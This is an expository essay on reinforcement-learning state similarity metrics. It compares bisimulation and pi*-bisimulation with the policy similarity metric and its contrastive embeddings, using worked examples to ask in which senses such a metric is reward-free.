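# Policy similarity metrics and contrastive behavioural embeddings: is state similarity based on optimal actions free of reward?

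## What would it mean for a measure of state similarity to be free of reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent encounters its environment as a series of states, such as board positions, video game frames or sets of robot sensor readings. Most interesting environments have far more states than any agent can visit, so researchers look for measures of state similarity. Such a measure assigns each pair of states a number, which is small when the two states should be treated alike. An agent can then apply what it learned in one state to other states that are similar.

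Most well-studied measures of state similarity depend on rewards, counting two states as similar if they yield similar rewards, now and later. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure that it calls reward-agnostic, the policy similarity metric (PSM), under which two states are close when the best actions in them, and in the states that follow, are the same. A measure free of reward would be useful to an agent facing states for which nobody has specified a reward, for instance after an ontology shift (a change in the concepts with which the agent describes the world). The agent might then assign each new state the value of the most similar familiar state. Whether this can work depends on what "free of reward" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a measure can be free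 of reward in one sense but not in another.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of rooms with a charger at the right-hand end. The states are the rooms, and the actions are left and right. Stepping onto the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, every other move gives a reward of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

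A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state; "always go left" is one. The value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state under that policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

Under "always go right", the room next to the charger is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. Under "always go left", they are all worth 0.

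An optimal policy $\pi^*$ achieves the highest possible value from every state. In the corridor it is "always go right". Its value function $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big),$$

which in words sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. An MDP can have several optimal policies but only one $V^*$. With a charger at each end of the corridor, a robot in the exact middle could go either way and expect the same reward. So a distance built on values never has to choose between tied policies, whereas a distance built on actions does.

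A pseudometric is a distance that is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero from any state to itself, but may also be zero between two different states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example of why this is useful. An agent has to find the shortest path to certain cells of a grid. Adding an exact copy of the grid, with a 50% chance at every move that the agent jumps to the other copy, doubles the number of states but doesn't change the problem. Each cell and its copy should therefore be at distance zero.

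An action with uncertain results leads to a probability distribution over next states. The Wasserstein distance extends a distance $d$ between states to a distance between such distributions. It is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to move the probability mass of one distribution onto the other, where mass moved from $s$ to $t$ travels a distance of $d(s,t)$. If one distribution puts all its mass on room A, the other splits its mass evenly between A and B, and $d(A,B)=4$, then half the mass stays put and half travels a distance of 4, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. When every action has a certain result, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states.

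### The bisimulation metric

The reward-based tradition starts from an equivalence relation, bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig adapted to MDPs in 2003 from the theory of concurrent processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same classes of bisimilar states. The relation has no degrees, so if the only difference between two states is that one reaches a rewarding state with probability 0.50 and the other with 0.51, they are not bisimilar, though an agent could treat them as one for any practical purpose.

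Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turned the relation into a distance. In the form that is now usual, it is the solution of

$$d(s,t)=\max_{a}\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big),$$

where $W(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance computed from $d$ itself. (Their version has separate weights on the two terms. The choice they call natural, $1-\gamma$ for rewards and $\gamma$ for transitions, only rescales every distance by $1-\gamma$.)

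The unknown $d$ appears on both sides, so one computes it in rounds, starting with every distance at zero and applying the right-hand side to every pair of states in each round. After one round the distances equal the differences in immediate reward, and after two they also include discounted differences one step ahead. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so for $\gamma<1$ the procedure converges to a unique answer.

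Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, recast this recursion as a game. A challenger picks an action to expose a difference between the two states, and a matcher pairs up the possible next states to keep the total low. The challenger collects the absolute difference between the two states' rewards, and the game moves on to the next pair. The distance is the discounted total under best play, so it consists entirely of differences in reward.

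What makes the metric attractive is a guarantee, which Ferns and colleagues proved up to their choice of weights:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left to act. Suppose that with $n$ steps left, the values of two states differ by no more than their distance after $n$ rounds. With one more step, the values of any given action in the two states differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. Turning one next-state distribution into the other requires moving probability mass between states, and by assumption each unit of mass changes in value by no more than the distance it moves. The expected values therefore differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Adding $\gamma$ times this distance to the reward difference gives the distance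 after $n+1$ rounds.

States a small distance apart are guaranteed to have similar values, but states with similar values can be far apart. In one of Castro's examples, two states both have the optimal value $10K$ at $\gamma=0.9$, for a reward $K$ of any size, yet the distance between them is $10K$. This is because the best action is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other, while the metric compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$ and takes the larger difference. The bound still holds, but it only limits the difference in value to at most $10K$, when the actual difference is zero.

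His remedy is to leave out actions that the agent would never take. For a fixed policy $\pi$, write $R^\pi(s)$ for the expected immediate reward in $s$ and $P^\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ for the distribution of next states. The on-policy, or $\pi$-bisimulation, metric is the solution of

$$d^\pi(s,t)=|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,P^\pi(\cdot\mid t)\big),$$

and much the same induction gives $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le d^\pi(s,t)$. Choose the optimal policy for $\pi$ and the result is the π\*-bisimulation metric, which bounds differences in $V^*$. In the example just given, an optimal value of $10K$ at $\gamma=0.9$ takes a payment of $K$ at every single step, so the two states earn identical streams of reward and their π\*-bisimulation distance is zero, as one would hope.

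States can have similar rewards without having similar actions, and it's easy to construct examples. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a toy MDP with two states in which the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The action with reward 1 differs between the states. The average reward is one half in both, so the $\pi$-bisimulation distance is zero although the policy behaves differently. They treat this as a defect and propose a revised metric that separates the two states and still bounds differences in value. Whether it is a defect depends on the purpose, because zero is the right distance if the metric only needs to compare the states' values.

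### Needing the reward to estimate the reward

Suppose an agent knows that a state $s$ is worth 10 and meets a new state $n$ at distance 2 from it. The guarantee implies that the value of $n$ is between 8 and 12. This seems well suited to states on which no reward has been defined, since the estimate comes from comparison alone.

The problem is that the distance of 2 was itself computed from rewards. Suppose that in both states the agent stays where it is whatever it does, and let $\gamma=0.9$. State $s$ gives a reward of 1 per step, so its value is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. State $n$ gives a reward of $x$ per step. The recursion is then $d=|1-x|+0.9\,d$, which gives $d=10\,|1-x|$. A distance of 2 therefore means that $x$ is either 0.8 or 1.2.

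Computing the distance of 2 requires knowing $x$. But anyone who knows $x$ can find the value of $n$ without the metric, because it is $10x$, which is exactly 8 or 12. The distance only narrows that value to an interval four units wide.

Partial knowledge of $x$ doesn't help much either. If we know only that $x$ lies within 0.2 of 1, then the distance is at most 2, and we recover the interval from 8 to 12. But this bound on $x$ is already a claim about the reward at the new state, and it gives the same interval without any metric.

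None of this counts against Ferns and colleagues, who assume from the start a fixed MDP that is fully known. Their aim was to shrink it: group states that lie within some tolerance of each other, solve the smaller problem, and use the metric to bound the error. In that setting the rewards are all available and the scarce thing is computation. (The metric is itself expensive. The cost of computing it grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states, and their own illustration was a grid of five cells by five.)

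The circularity becomes a problem when someone wants to use the metric on unfamiliar states. Agarwal and colleagues used one such method, an older technique by Castro and Precup, as a baseline. For each state of a new environment, it finds the closest match in a known one and copies the action. They note that it is impractical for its stated purpose because it assumes oracle access to the dynamics and rewards of the unseen environments.

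Learning the metric from data still requires reward. Castro trained neural networks to predict bisimulation distances from sampled transitions, and the training target for each pair of states is the observed difference in reward plus the discounted prediction for the next pair. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an encoder learns to make the distances between state codes match $\pi$-bisimulation distances, and the weight on the reward term must be strictly positive. A trained network can output a distance for two states whose rewards it has never received. But the guarantee holds for the true distance, not for the network's estimate, which is reliable only to the extent that rewards in the new states follow the pattern of the old ones.

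Deleting the reward term makes every distance start at zero and stay there, so all states become identical. Ferns and colleagues give a small example with four states and one action, where only one state, $v$, can have a nonzero reward. If the reward at $v$ is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, $v$ is not bisimilar to any other state, and two of the others, $s$ and $t$, are bisimilar to each other only if they have the same chance of moving to $v$. A metric built by this kind of recursion needs some local difference to start from, so a metric that doesn't use reward needs another source for that difference.

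### Three senses of "reward-free"

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) divides representations into reward-based ones, which are influenced by the task's rewards, and reward-free ones, which focus on the environment's dynamics and visual features. That division is too coarse for a metric built on optimal actions, because an optimal policy is neither a reward nor a fact about the dynamics alone. Describing such a metric requires separate names for three properties.

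1. A metric is *free in its formula* if no reward values appear in its definition.
2. A metric is *free given the policy* if it stays the same under every change of reward that leaves the optimal policy alone.
3. A metric is *free outright* if it stays the same whatever the reward.

A metric that is free outright is also free given the policy, because no change of reward affects it. Being free in the formula implies neither of the other two. The distance $|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|$ has no $R$ in its formula, but $V^*$ depends on the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes every nonzero distance ten times larger. A metric can also be free given the policy without being free in the formula. For example, a procedure that uses a full table of rewards to find the best action in each state, then compares only those actions, is free given the policy, at least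 where each state has a single best action. The smallest number of moves between two cells of a grid is a distance that is free outright. It depends only on the transitions, so it carries no information about which cells are worth reaching.

The π\*-bisimulation metric has none of the three properties. Its formula contains a reward term, and the four-state example shows that it is not free outright, because with a single action the optimal policy's behaviour is the only behaviour and the two bisimulation metrics coincide. Showing that it is not free given the policy is a little harder. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes all the distances, but this isn't enough, because it looks like only a change of units, which disappears if rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Ferns and colleagues do.

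An example from Agarwal and colleagues still holds after the rescaling. Two environments each have a start, middle and end state, labelled $x_0, x_1, x_2$ in the first and $y_0, y_1, y_2$ in the second. In both, the optimal action is $a_0$ at the start and $a_1$ in the middle. Each of these actions earns a reward of $r_x$ in the first environment and $r_y$ in the second, and all other rewards are zero. The π\*-bisimulation distance between the two start states is $(1+\gamma)\,|r_y-r_x|$, which is zero when both rewards are 1. Raising $r_y$ to 3 increases the distance to 3.8 at $\gamma=0.9$, although no optimal action has changed. $x_0$ is then closer to $y_1$, at a distance of 2.9, than to $y_0$, so an agent that copied the optimal action of the nearest state in the other environment would take $a_1$ at $x_0$, where $a_0$ is optimal.

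The three properties differ in what someone must know to compute a distance between states that have no defined reward. A metric that is free outright needs no reward or objective; a description of the states and how they lead to one another can be enough. One that is free given the policy needs no reward magnitudes, but it may still need the best action in those states. One that is free in the formula may still need a reward function, because a symbol in the formula may stand for something that only a reward function can supply. Agarwal and colleagues call the policy similarity metric reward-agnostic, and offer this as a reason to expect it to generalise better than metrics that rely on reward information. But its formula contains an optimal policy, which is optimal for some reward, so the label leaves open which of the three properties the metric has.

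## How does the policy similarity metric compare two states?

The π\*-bisimulation metric adds up differences in reward along the paths that optimal agents would take from two states. The policy similarity metric follows the same paths but adds up differences in action. Agarwal and colleagues define it as the solution of

$$d^*(x,y)=\mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big)+\gamma\,W(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid x),\,P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$

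Here $\pi^*(x)$ is the optimal policy's probability distribution over actions in $x$, DIST is some distance between two such distributions, and $P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of next states when the agent acts optimally. The first term measures how differently an optimal agent acts now in the two states. The second measures how differently it acts afterwards, with a discount. No reward value appears in the formula, so the metric is free of reward in that sense.

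The two states usually belong to different environments, such as two levels of the same game. The environments may have different states, but they must share one set of actions. Agarwal and colleagues treat all the environments as one large MDP, in which each state keeps the transitions and optimal policy of its own environment. Because an agent never moves from one environment to another, the distance between a state in the first and a state in the second depends on no other distances except those between pairs that also have one state from each. Comparing an environment of 50 states with one of 60 therefore takes 3,000 distances.

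### Distances between actions

When there are finitely many actions, the authors use the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one policy always goes right and another goes right with probability 0.7 and jumps with probability 0.3, the distance between them is 0.3. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. Between two such policies, the total variation distance is 0 where they agree and 1 where they don't, so the metric is a discounted count of disagreements. It can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

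Total variation works badly for continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. A policy that always applies a torque of 0.50 is at distance 1 from a policy that always applies 0.51 and from one that always applies −0.50. For these problems, the metric instead uses the absolute difference between the two policies' mean actions, summed over the joints. This gives 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Comparing means can hide differences between policies with some randomness. For example, a car that swerves left or right around a post with equal probability has the same mean steering angle as a car that drives straight into it.

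Strictly, each choice of DIST defines a separate policy similarity metric. Other local differences can also replace DIST in the recursion. Echchahed and Castro describe an "action-bisimulation" metric by Rudolph and colleagues (2024), whose local term comes from a network trained to infer which action led from one state to the next. That term reflects what the agent can control and requires neither a reward nor an optimal policy, whereas the policy similarity metric requires the optimal policy in every state it compares.

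### Why there is exactly one solution

This definition, like those of the bisimulation metrics, has the unknown distance on both sides of the equation. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if DIST has an upper limit.

Let $d$ and $d'$ be two candidate distances, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap between them over all pairs of states. The Wasserstein distance under $d'$ between two next-state distributions comes from the transport plan that minimizes the average distance probability mass moves, as measured by $d'$. If we measure the same plan with $d$ instead, its average rises by at most $\delta$, because the total mass is 1 and the distance for each unit of mass rises by at most $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance under $d$ is the minimum over all plans, so it is no larger than this average. The same argument holds with $d$ and $d'$ swapped, so the two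 Wasserstein distances differ by at most $\delta$.

Next, put each candidate into the right-hand side of the definition. The DIST term is the same for both and cancels. What remains differs by at most $\gamma\delta$, so every round of the recursion brings the candidates closer together by a factor of at least $\gamma$. If both had been solutions, the right-hand side would have returned them unchanged, and $\delta$ would be no larger than $\gamma\delta$. For $\gamma<1$ this forces $\delta=0$. The same shrinking shows that a solution exists, since repeated application settles down whatever the starting point. (Mathematicians call this the Banach fixed-point theorem.)

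The proof uses only the upper limit of DIST, so replacing rewards with actions does not affect the mathematics of the recursion. The bound on differences in value no longer holds, because its proof relied on the reward term. The paper instead proves a theorem about how far an agent departs from optimal behaviour when it copies actions from the nearest known state. The metric is unique only for a given optimal policy, so an MDP with several optimal policies can have several policy similarity metrics.

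### Filling in a table

The calculation is simplest in a deterministic environment, where the Wasserstein term reduces to the distance between the two next states. Write $x_0, x_1, x_2,\dots$ for the states that an optimal agent passes through in the first environment and $y_0, y_1, y_2,\dots$ for those in the second. The recursion becomes

$$d^*(x_i,y_j)=\mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x_i),\pi^*(y_j)\big)+\gamma\,d^*(x_{i+1},y_{j+1}),$$

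and writing it out in full gives

$$d^*(x_i,y_j)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x_{i+t}),\pi^*(y_{j+t})\big).$$

The metric can be computed from one optimal trajectory in each environment, using a table with a row for every state of the first trajectory and a column for every state of the second. Each cell starts with the distance between the optimal actions in its two states. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the corner where both trajectories have finished, adding to each cell $\gamma$ times the completed cell one row down and one column to the right. If one trajectory ends before the other, it can stay at its last state. Each cell takes one multiplication and one addition, far less computation than solving an optimal transport problem for every pair of states.

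The calculation takes two lists of states, with the optimal action for each state. It needs no rewards or transition model, but someone has to supply the optimal actions. If the environment is stochastic, a recorded trajectory contains only one of the possible next states at each step, so the computed distances are estimates.

### Two jumps

The main test case for the policy similarity metric is the jumping task from *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018). *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021) describes it as a task in which a white block must jump over a grey square. The agent receives only the screen's pixels and has two actions, right and jump. The square can be in 26 positions and the floor at 11 heights. The block has to jump at one particular distance from the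 square, or it will eventually hit the square.

Suppose in trajectory $x$ the block goes right for three steps and then jumps. In trajectory $y$ the square is two steps further away, so the block goes right for five steps and then jumps. In both trajectories, the block goes right after the jump. Let $\gamma=0.99$ and let the action distance be total variation.

The last disagreement between trajectories that start together comes when $y$ jumps. By then $x$ is past its own jump and goes right, so this pair of states is at distance 1. One step earlier both go right, which gives $0+0.99\times1=0.99$. One step before that, $x$ jumps and $y$ does not, which gives $1+0.99\times0.99=1.9801$. In the three steps before that, both go right, and each step multiplies the distance by 0.99. The distance between the two starting states is therefore

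$$0.99^3+0.99^5\approx1.92.$$

The start of $x$ and the third state of $y$ are both three steps from the jump. Their optimal actions are the same now and at every later step, so the distance between them is 0, although the two screens look different and may have the floor at different heights. The table lists some other distances.

| | $x$: 3 steps to jump | $x$: 2 steps | $x$: 1 step | $x$: jumping | $x$: after jump |
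|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$: 5 steps to jump | 1.92 | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| $y$: 3 steps to jump | 0 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| $y$: jumping | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $y$: after jump | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |

The distance is zero, as one would want, between states that are the same number of steps from the jump. Less intuitively, a misalignment of one step gives about as large a distance as a misalignment of two or three, because every misaligned pair of states before the jump has two disagreements ahead of it, one at each jump. A state before the jump and a state after it have only one disagreement ahead, so the states of $x$ nearest to the start of $y$ are the ones after the jump, at a distance of 0.95.

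This does no harm if the agent only copies actions. It copies "right" from a state after the jump, and "right" is correct both five and four steps from the square. It then reaches a state with an exact match and jumps on time. But the nonzero distances don't measure how far apart two situations are in the game.

The discount factor determines how much a distant disagreement matters. At $\gamma=0.5$ the two starting states would be only 0.16 apart, since their first disagreement is three steps away.

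### When rewards differ and actions agree

The earlier example with two three-state environments shows why Agarwal and colleagues wanted to leave rewards out. The optimal actions are $a_0$ and then $a_1$ in both environments, but each gives a reward of $r_x=1$ in the first and $r_y=3$ in the second. The other action gives no reward and leads straight to the end state. At $\gamma=0.9$, the π\*-bisimulation distance from $x_0$ to the middle state $y_1$ is 2.9, which is less than the distance of 3.8 to its true counterpart $y_0$.

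The ordinary bisimulation metric makes the same mistake. The distance from $x_0$ to $y_0$ is again 3.8, since $a_0$ is the action that separates them most. For $x_0$ and $y_1$, action $a_0$ gives $1+0.9\times1=1.9$, because only the first environment has anything left to pay. Action $a_1$ pays 0 at $x_0$ and 3 at $y_1$, and ends the run in both. The larger figure is 3.0, still less than 3.8, and an agent that copied $a_1$ from $y_1$ would end the run with nothing. (The end state $y_2$ is closer still, at 1.9, but has no action worth copying.)

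For $r_y>r_x$ the general formulas are

$$d(x_0,y_0)=(1+\gamma)(r_y-r_x),\qquad d(x_0,y_1)=\max\big((1+\gamma)\,r_x,\;r_y\big),$$

and the wrong state comes out closer as soon as $r_y$ exceeds $(1+1/\gamma)\,r_x$, which here means 2.11 times $r_x$. The mistake goes in one direction only. An agent that knows the first environment and enters the second would match $y_0$ with $x_0$ correctly, at 3.8 against 5.7 for $x_1$. The trouble arises for an agent moving from the environment with large payments to the one with small payments.

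Under the policy similarity metric, $x_0$ and $y_0$ are at distance 0, because the optimal actions from both are $a_0$ and then $a_1$. The distance between $x_0$ and $y_1$ is at least 1, because their first optimal actions differ. Both results hold for any positive $r_x$ and $r_y$.

Rescaling the rewards of each environment to a maximum of 1 would fix the problem for this pair, but not for every pair. Suppose the first environment gives a reward of 1 for each optimal action, and the second gives 0.05 at the start and 1 in the middle. Both already have a maximum of 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The π\*-bisimulation distance from $x_0$ is 0.95 to $y_0$ and 0.90 to $y_1$, so $x_0$ is still closer to the wrong match, $y_1$.

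Proposition C.1 in the appendix of Agarwal and colleagues makes the point in general. There are environments in which states at policy similarity distance 0 are as far apart under the π\*-bisimulation metric as the range of rewards allows, to within any margin one chooses. A pair of one-state environments is enough to see why. The agent never leaves its state, and $a_0$ beats $a_1$ in both environments. In one of them, $a_0$ pays the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and $a_1$ pays less. In the other, $a_0$ pays $R_{\min}+\varepsilon$ and $a_1$ pays the minimum, $R_{\min}$. The optimal actions always agree, so the policy similarity distance is 0. The rewards differ by the same amount at every step, so the π\*-bisimulation distance is

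$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, that is just short of 100, and no two states can be more than 100 apart.

The policy similarity metric also separates states with equal rewards but different optimal actions, which the π\*-bisimulation metric can't do. In their slides, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of 1 at every step. Two states can therefore be close under either metric and far apart under the other.

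Sensitivity to the size of rewards is a drawback in a similarity metric only when the metric is used to choose actions. For predicting values, a reward of 3 should count as different from a reward of 1. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the reward-based bisimulation metric to arbitrary pairs of MDPs. They prove that the extended metric is symmetric and satisfies a triangle inequality across MDPs, and they derive tighter bounds for policy transfer than the standard metric gives.

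### States after which the same action is always best

If each state has one best action and transitions are deterministic, two states are at distance 0 exactly when optimal agents starting from them would take the same sequence of actions. The states the agents reach matter only if they lead to different optimal actions.

In the corridor with a charger at the right-hand end, the best action is "right" in every room. All the rooms are therefore at distance 0 from one another under the policy similarity metric, although their values are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. The π\*-bisimulation distance between the last two rooms is 19, even though their values differ by only 1. Under the policy similarity metric, the rooms of a corridor five thousand rooms long would also be at distance 0 from these.

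The jumping task has the same feature. Once the block has jumped, it goes right until the end, so the metric merges all the later states. Agarwal shows this in a two-dimensional plot of the representations a network learned from the metric. The states fall into two sets, those before the jump and those after it, when actions no longer affect the outcome. If actions have no effect, every action is optimal, so the later states are at distance 0 only because the policies choose the same one.

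Merging these states is harmless and saves effort for an agent that only needs to know what to do next. But the merged states can have any values, so you can't infer a state's value from its neighbours.

### Actions need the same labels

DIST compares actions by name. If the corridor is reversed so that the charger is at the left-hand end, the best action becomes "left" everywhere. A person would see the same task, but the optimal actions in the two corridors disagree at every step, so the distance between corresponding rooms is as large as the number of remaining steps permits.

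Taylor, Precup and Panangaden addressed the same weakness in the ordinary bisimulation metric in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. Their example is a cross-shaped maze with a reward in the centre and four arms of six cells, numbered outwards as N1 to N6, S1 to S6 and so on. Going south from N6 is equivalent to going north from S6, but bisimulation only compares actions with the same name, so no two cells are bisimilar. Their "lax" version ignores the names and matches two states if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and equivalent results. When they grouped states using a metric based on lax bisimulation, the 25 cells collapsed to about six or seven groups, close to a division by distance from the centre.

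The policy similarity metric would group the cells differently. Suppose that moves always succeed, that the run ends at the centre, and that $\gamma=0.9$. The optimal paths from N6 and S6 differ on all six moves, so these cells are $1+0.9+\dots+0.9^5\approx4.69$ apart. The optimal paths from N6 and its neighbour N5 match for five moves, so these cells are at most 0.59 apart. Castro's on-policy metric had removed the need for matching action labels, since it compares only the rewards and next states that a policy produces. The policy similarity metric needs matching labels again because it compares actions instead of rewards.

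If the policy similarity metric let each state rename its actions freely, it would treat all states as identical. The single best action in any state could match the single best action in any other, so every local difference would be 0. Lax bisimulation avoids this because it matches actions with different names only if their rewards and consequences match, so the rewards keep different states apart. The policy similarity metric doesn't use rewards, so to match actions with different names it would need one fixed translation of the actions for the whole environment, such as "left here means right there". Someone would have to know or find that translation before computing any distances.

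## How is the metric turned into a learned representation?

A table of distances covers only the states on recorded trajectories. An agent that enters a new level sees screens that aren't in the table, so it needs a function that takes any screen and places it near familiar screens that require the same behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues train a neural network to do this. It turns each state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of similar states together and those of dissimilar states apart. The resulting embeddings are called contrastive metric embeddings (CMEs). The procedure works with any distance between states, and when that distance is the policy similarity metric (PSM), the embeddings are called policy similarity embeddings (PSEs).

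Training has five steps, which take different inputs:

1. Obtain an optimal policy, or a good approximation, for every training environment. This takes a reward function from which to plan or learn the policy, or a demonstrator who already acts well.
2. Run the policies and compute the PSM between the states of each pair of trajectories. This takes the policies from step 1, both to reach the states and to supply the action in each.
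3. Convert the distances into similarities between 0 and 1. This takes only the distances and a scale $\beta$, which the experimenter chooses.
4. Match each state with the most similar state of the other trajectory and compute a contrastive loss. This takes the similarities and the screens, so the policy matters only through step 2.
5. Add the contrastive loss to the loss that trains the agent to act. If the agent learns by imitation, this takes the expert's actions. If it learns by reinforcement, it takes rewards.

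So steps 1 and 5 use a reward function or a demonstrator directly, and steps 2 to 4 depend on whatever objective the policy is optimal for.

In the jumping task the first step is trivial, because the optimal rule is known. Agarwal describes training sets of 18 tasks, with the remaining 268 combinations of square position and floor height kept for testing. The 18 tasks form 153 pairs. Each trajectory has 57 states, so each pair has a table of 3,249 distances, and the whole training set has about 497,000. The distances don't depend on the network, so they need to be computed only once, before training starts.

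If the optimal policy is unknown, a policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning can replace it, but the agent then has to solve the training tasks before the embedding can help it with new ones. The second step also restricts which states the network learns from. A block that jumps too early ends up in a state that no optimal trajectory visits, so the contrastive loss never includes that state.

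### The loss and its weights

The conversion in step 3 is

$$\Gamma(x,y)=\exp\!\big(-d^*(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

States at distance 0 have similarity 1, states at distance $\beta$ have similarity 0.37, and the similarity approaches 0 beyond that.

Now take a state $y$ from one trajectory, called the anchor. The state of the other trajectory with the highest similarity to $y$ is the positive, $\tilde x$. All other states $x'$ of that trajectory are negatives. The loss for this anchor is

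$$\ell(y)=-\log\frac{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x,y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x,y)}+\sum_{x'\ne\tilde x}\big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Only $s$ depends on the network, while every $\Gamma$ is a fixed number from the table. The fraction is the positive's share of a total that includes a contribution from every state. The loss falls as this share rises, which happens when the anchor's embedding is closer in direction to the positive's than to the negatives'. The full loss averages over all anchors in a trajectory.

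The formula modifies the loss of SimCLR, an earlier method for learning image representations without labels. SimCLR weights all negatives equally. This makes sense for photographs, because two randomly chosen images rarely show the same thing, but in a game many states require the same behaviour. For instance, all states after the jump are at distance 0 from one another. If the anchor is one of them, one post-jump state from the other trajectory becomes the positive, and the rest would count as negatives even though they are just as similar to the anchor. The weight $1-\Gamma(x',y)$ removes them from the sum.

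Suppose the positive and the anchor have a cosine of 0.9, and there are two negatives, each with a cosine of 0.8. One negative is behaviourally equivalent to the anchor, so its similarity is 1 and its weight is 0. The other is very different, with a weight of practically 1. The positive is an exact match. At $\lambda=1$ the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.8}}\approx0.64.$$

If both negatives counted equally, it would be

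$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+2e^{0.8}}\approx1.03.$$

The extra 0.39 penalizes placing an equivalent state close to the anchor, where it should be. The slopes of the loss show the effect on training more clearly. With equal weights, a small increase in either negative's cosine raises the loss at a rate of 0.32, so half of the total push away from the anchor falls on a state that should stay where it is. With the metric's weights, that state receives no push, and the non-equivalent state receives a push of 0.48.

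The parameter $\lambda$ is the inverse of the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between cosines. At $\lambda=1$, a negative with a cosine of 0.8 contributes 90% as much as the positive, whose cosine is 0.9. At $\lambda=10$ (a temperature of 0.1), it contributes 37% as much, and the loss in the example falls to 0.31. Low temperatures therefore concentrate training on the negatives hardest to tell from the positive.

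Counterintuitively, a lower similarity between the anchor and its positive, which lowers the weight on the positive, strengthens the pull between them. If the positive in the example had a similarity of 0.5, its share of the total would fall from 0.52 to 0.36, and the pull on it, which is $\lambda$ times one minus the share, would rise from 0.48 to 0.64. The loss would be 1.03, as it was with equal weights, because halving the positive's term has the same effect as doubling the negative's. An anchor with no good match still gets a positive, and the loss pulls the two together at least as hard as it would an exact match with the same cosines.

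The loss only compares cosine similarities, so it doesn't require a specific cosine for each distance. After training, states with the same future behaviour should be closer together than states with different future behaviour, but the embeddings of two states don't give the PSM distance between them.

### What a scale of 0.01 does

For the jumping task, Agarwal and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$. With this setting almost nothing remains of the metric's gradations.

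The optimal policies in the jumping task are deterministic, so every disagreement between them counts as 1 before discounting. The smallest possible nonzero distance comes from a single disagreement as late as possible. On a trajectory of 57 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, this is

$$0.99^{56}\approx0.57,$$

and the corresponding similarity is $e^{-57}$, or roughly $2\times10^{-25}$. All other nonzero distances give even smaller similarities. So every negative has a weight of either exactly 0 or, for any practical purpose, 1. (This is a calculation from the paper's settings, not a result that the paper reports.)

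The graded metric has become a yes-or-no test of whether optimal agents will act identically from the two states until the end. A disagreement would have to be about 495 steps away to leave the similarity as high as one half. The discount factor, which was supposed to make distant disagreements matter less, has no visible effect on the weights of the negatives.

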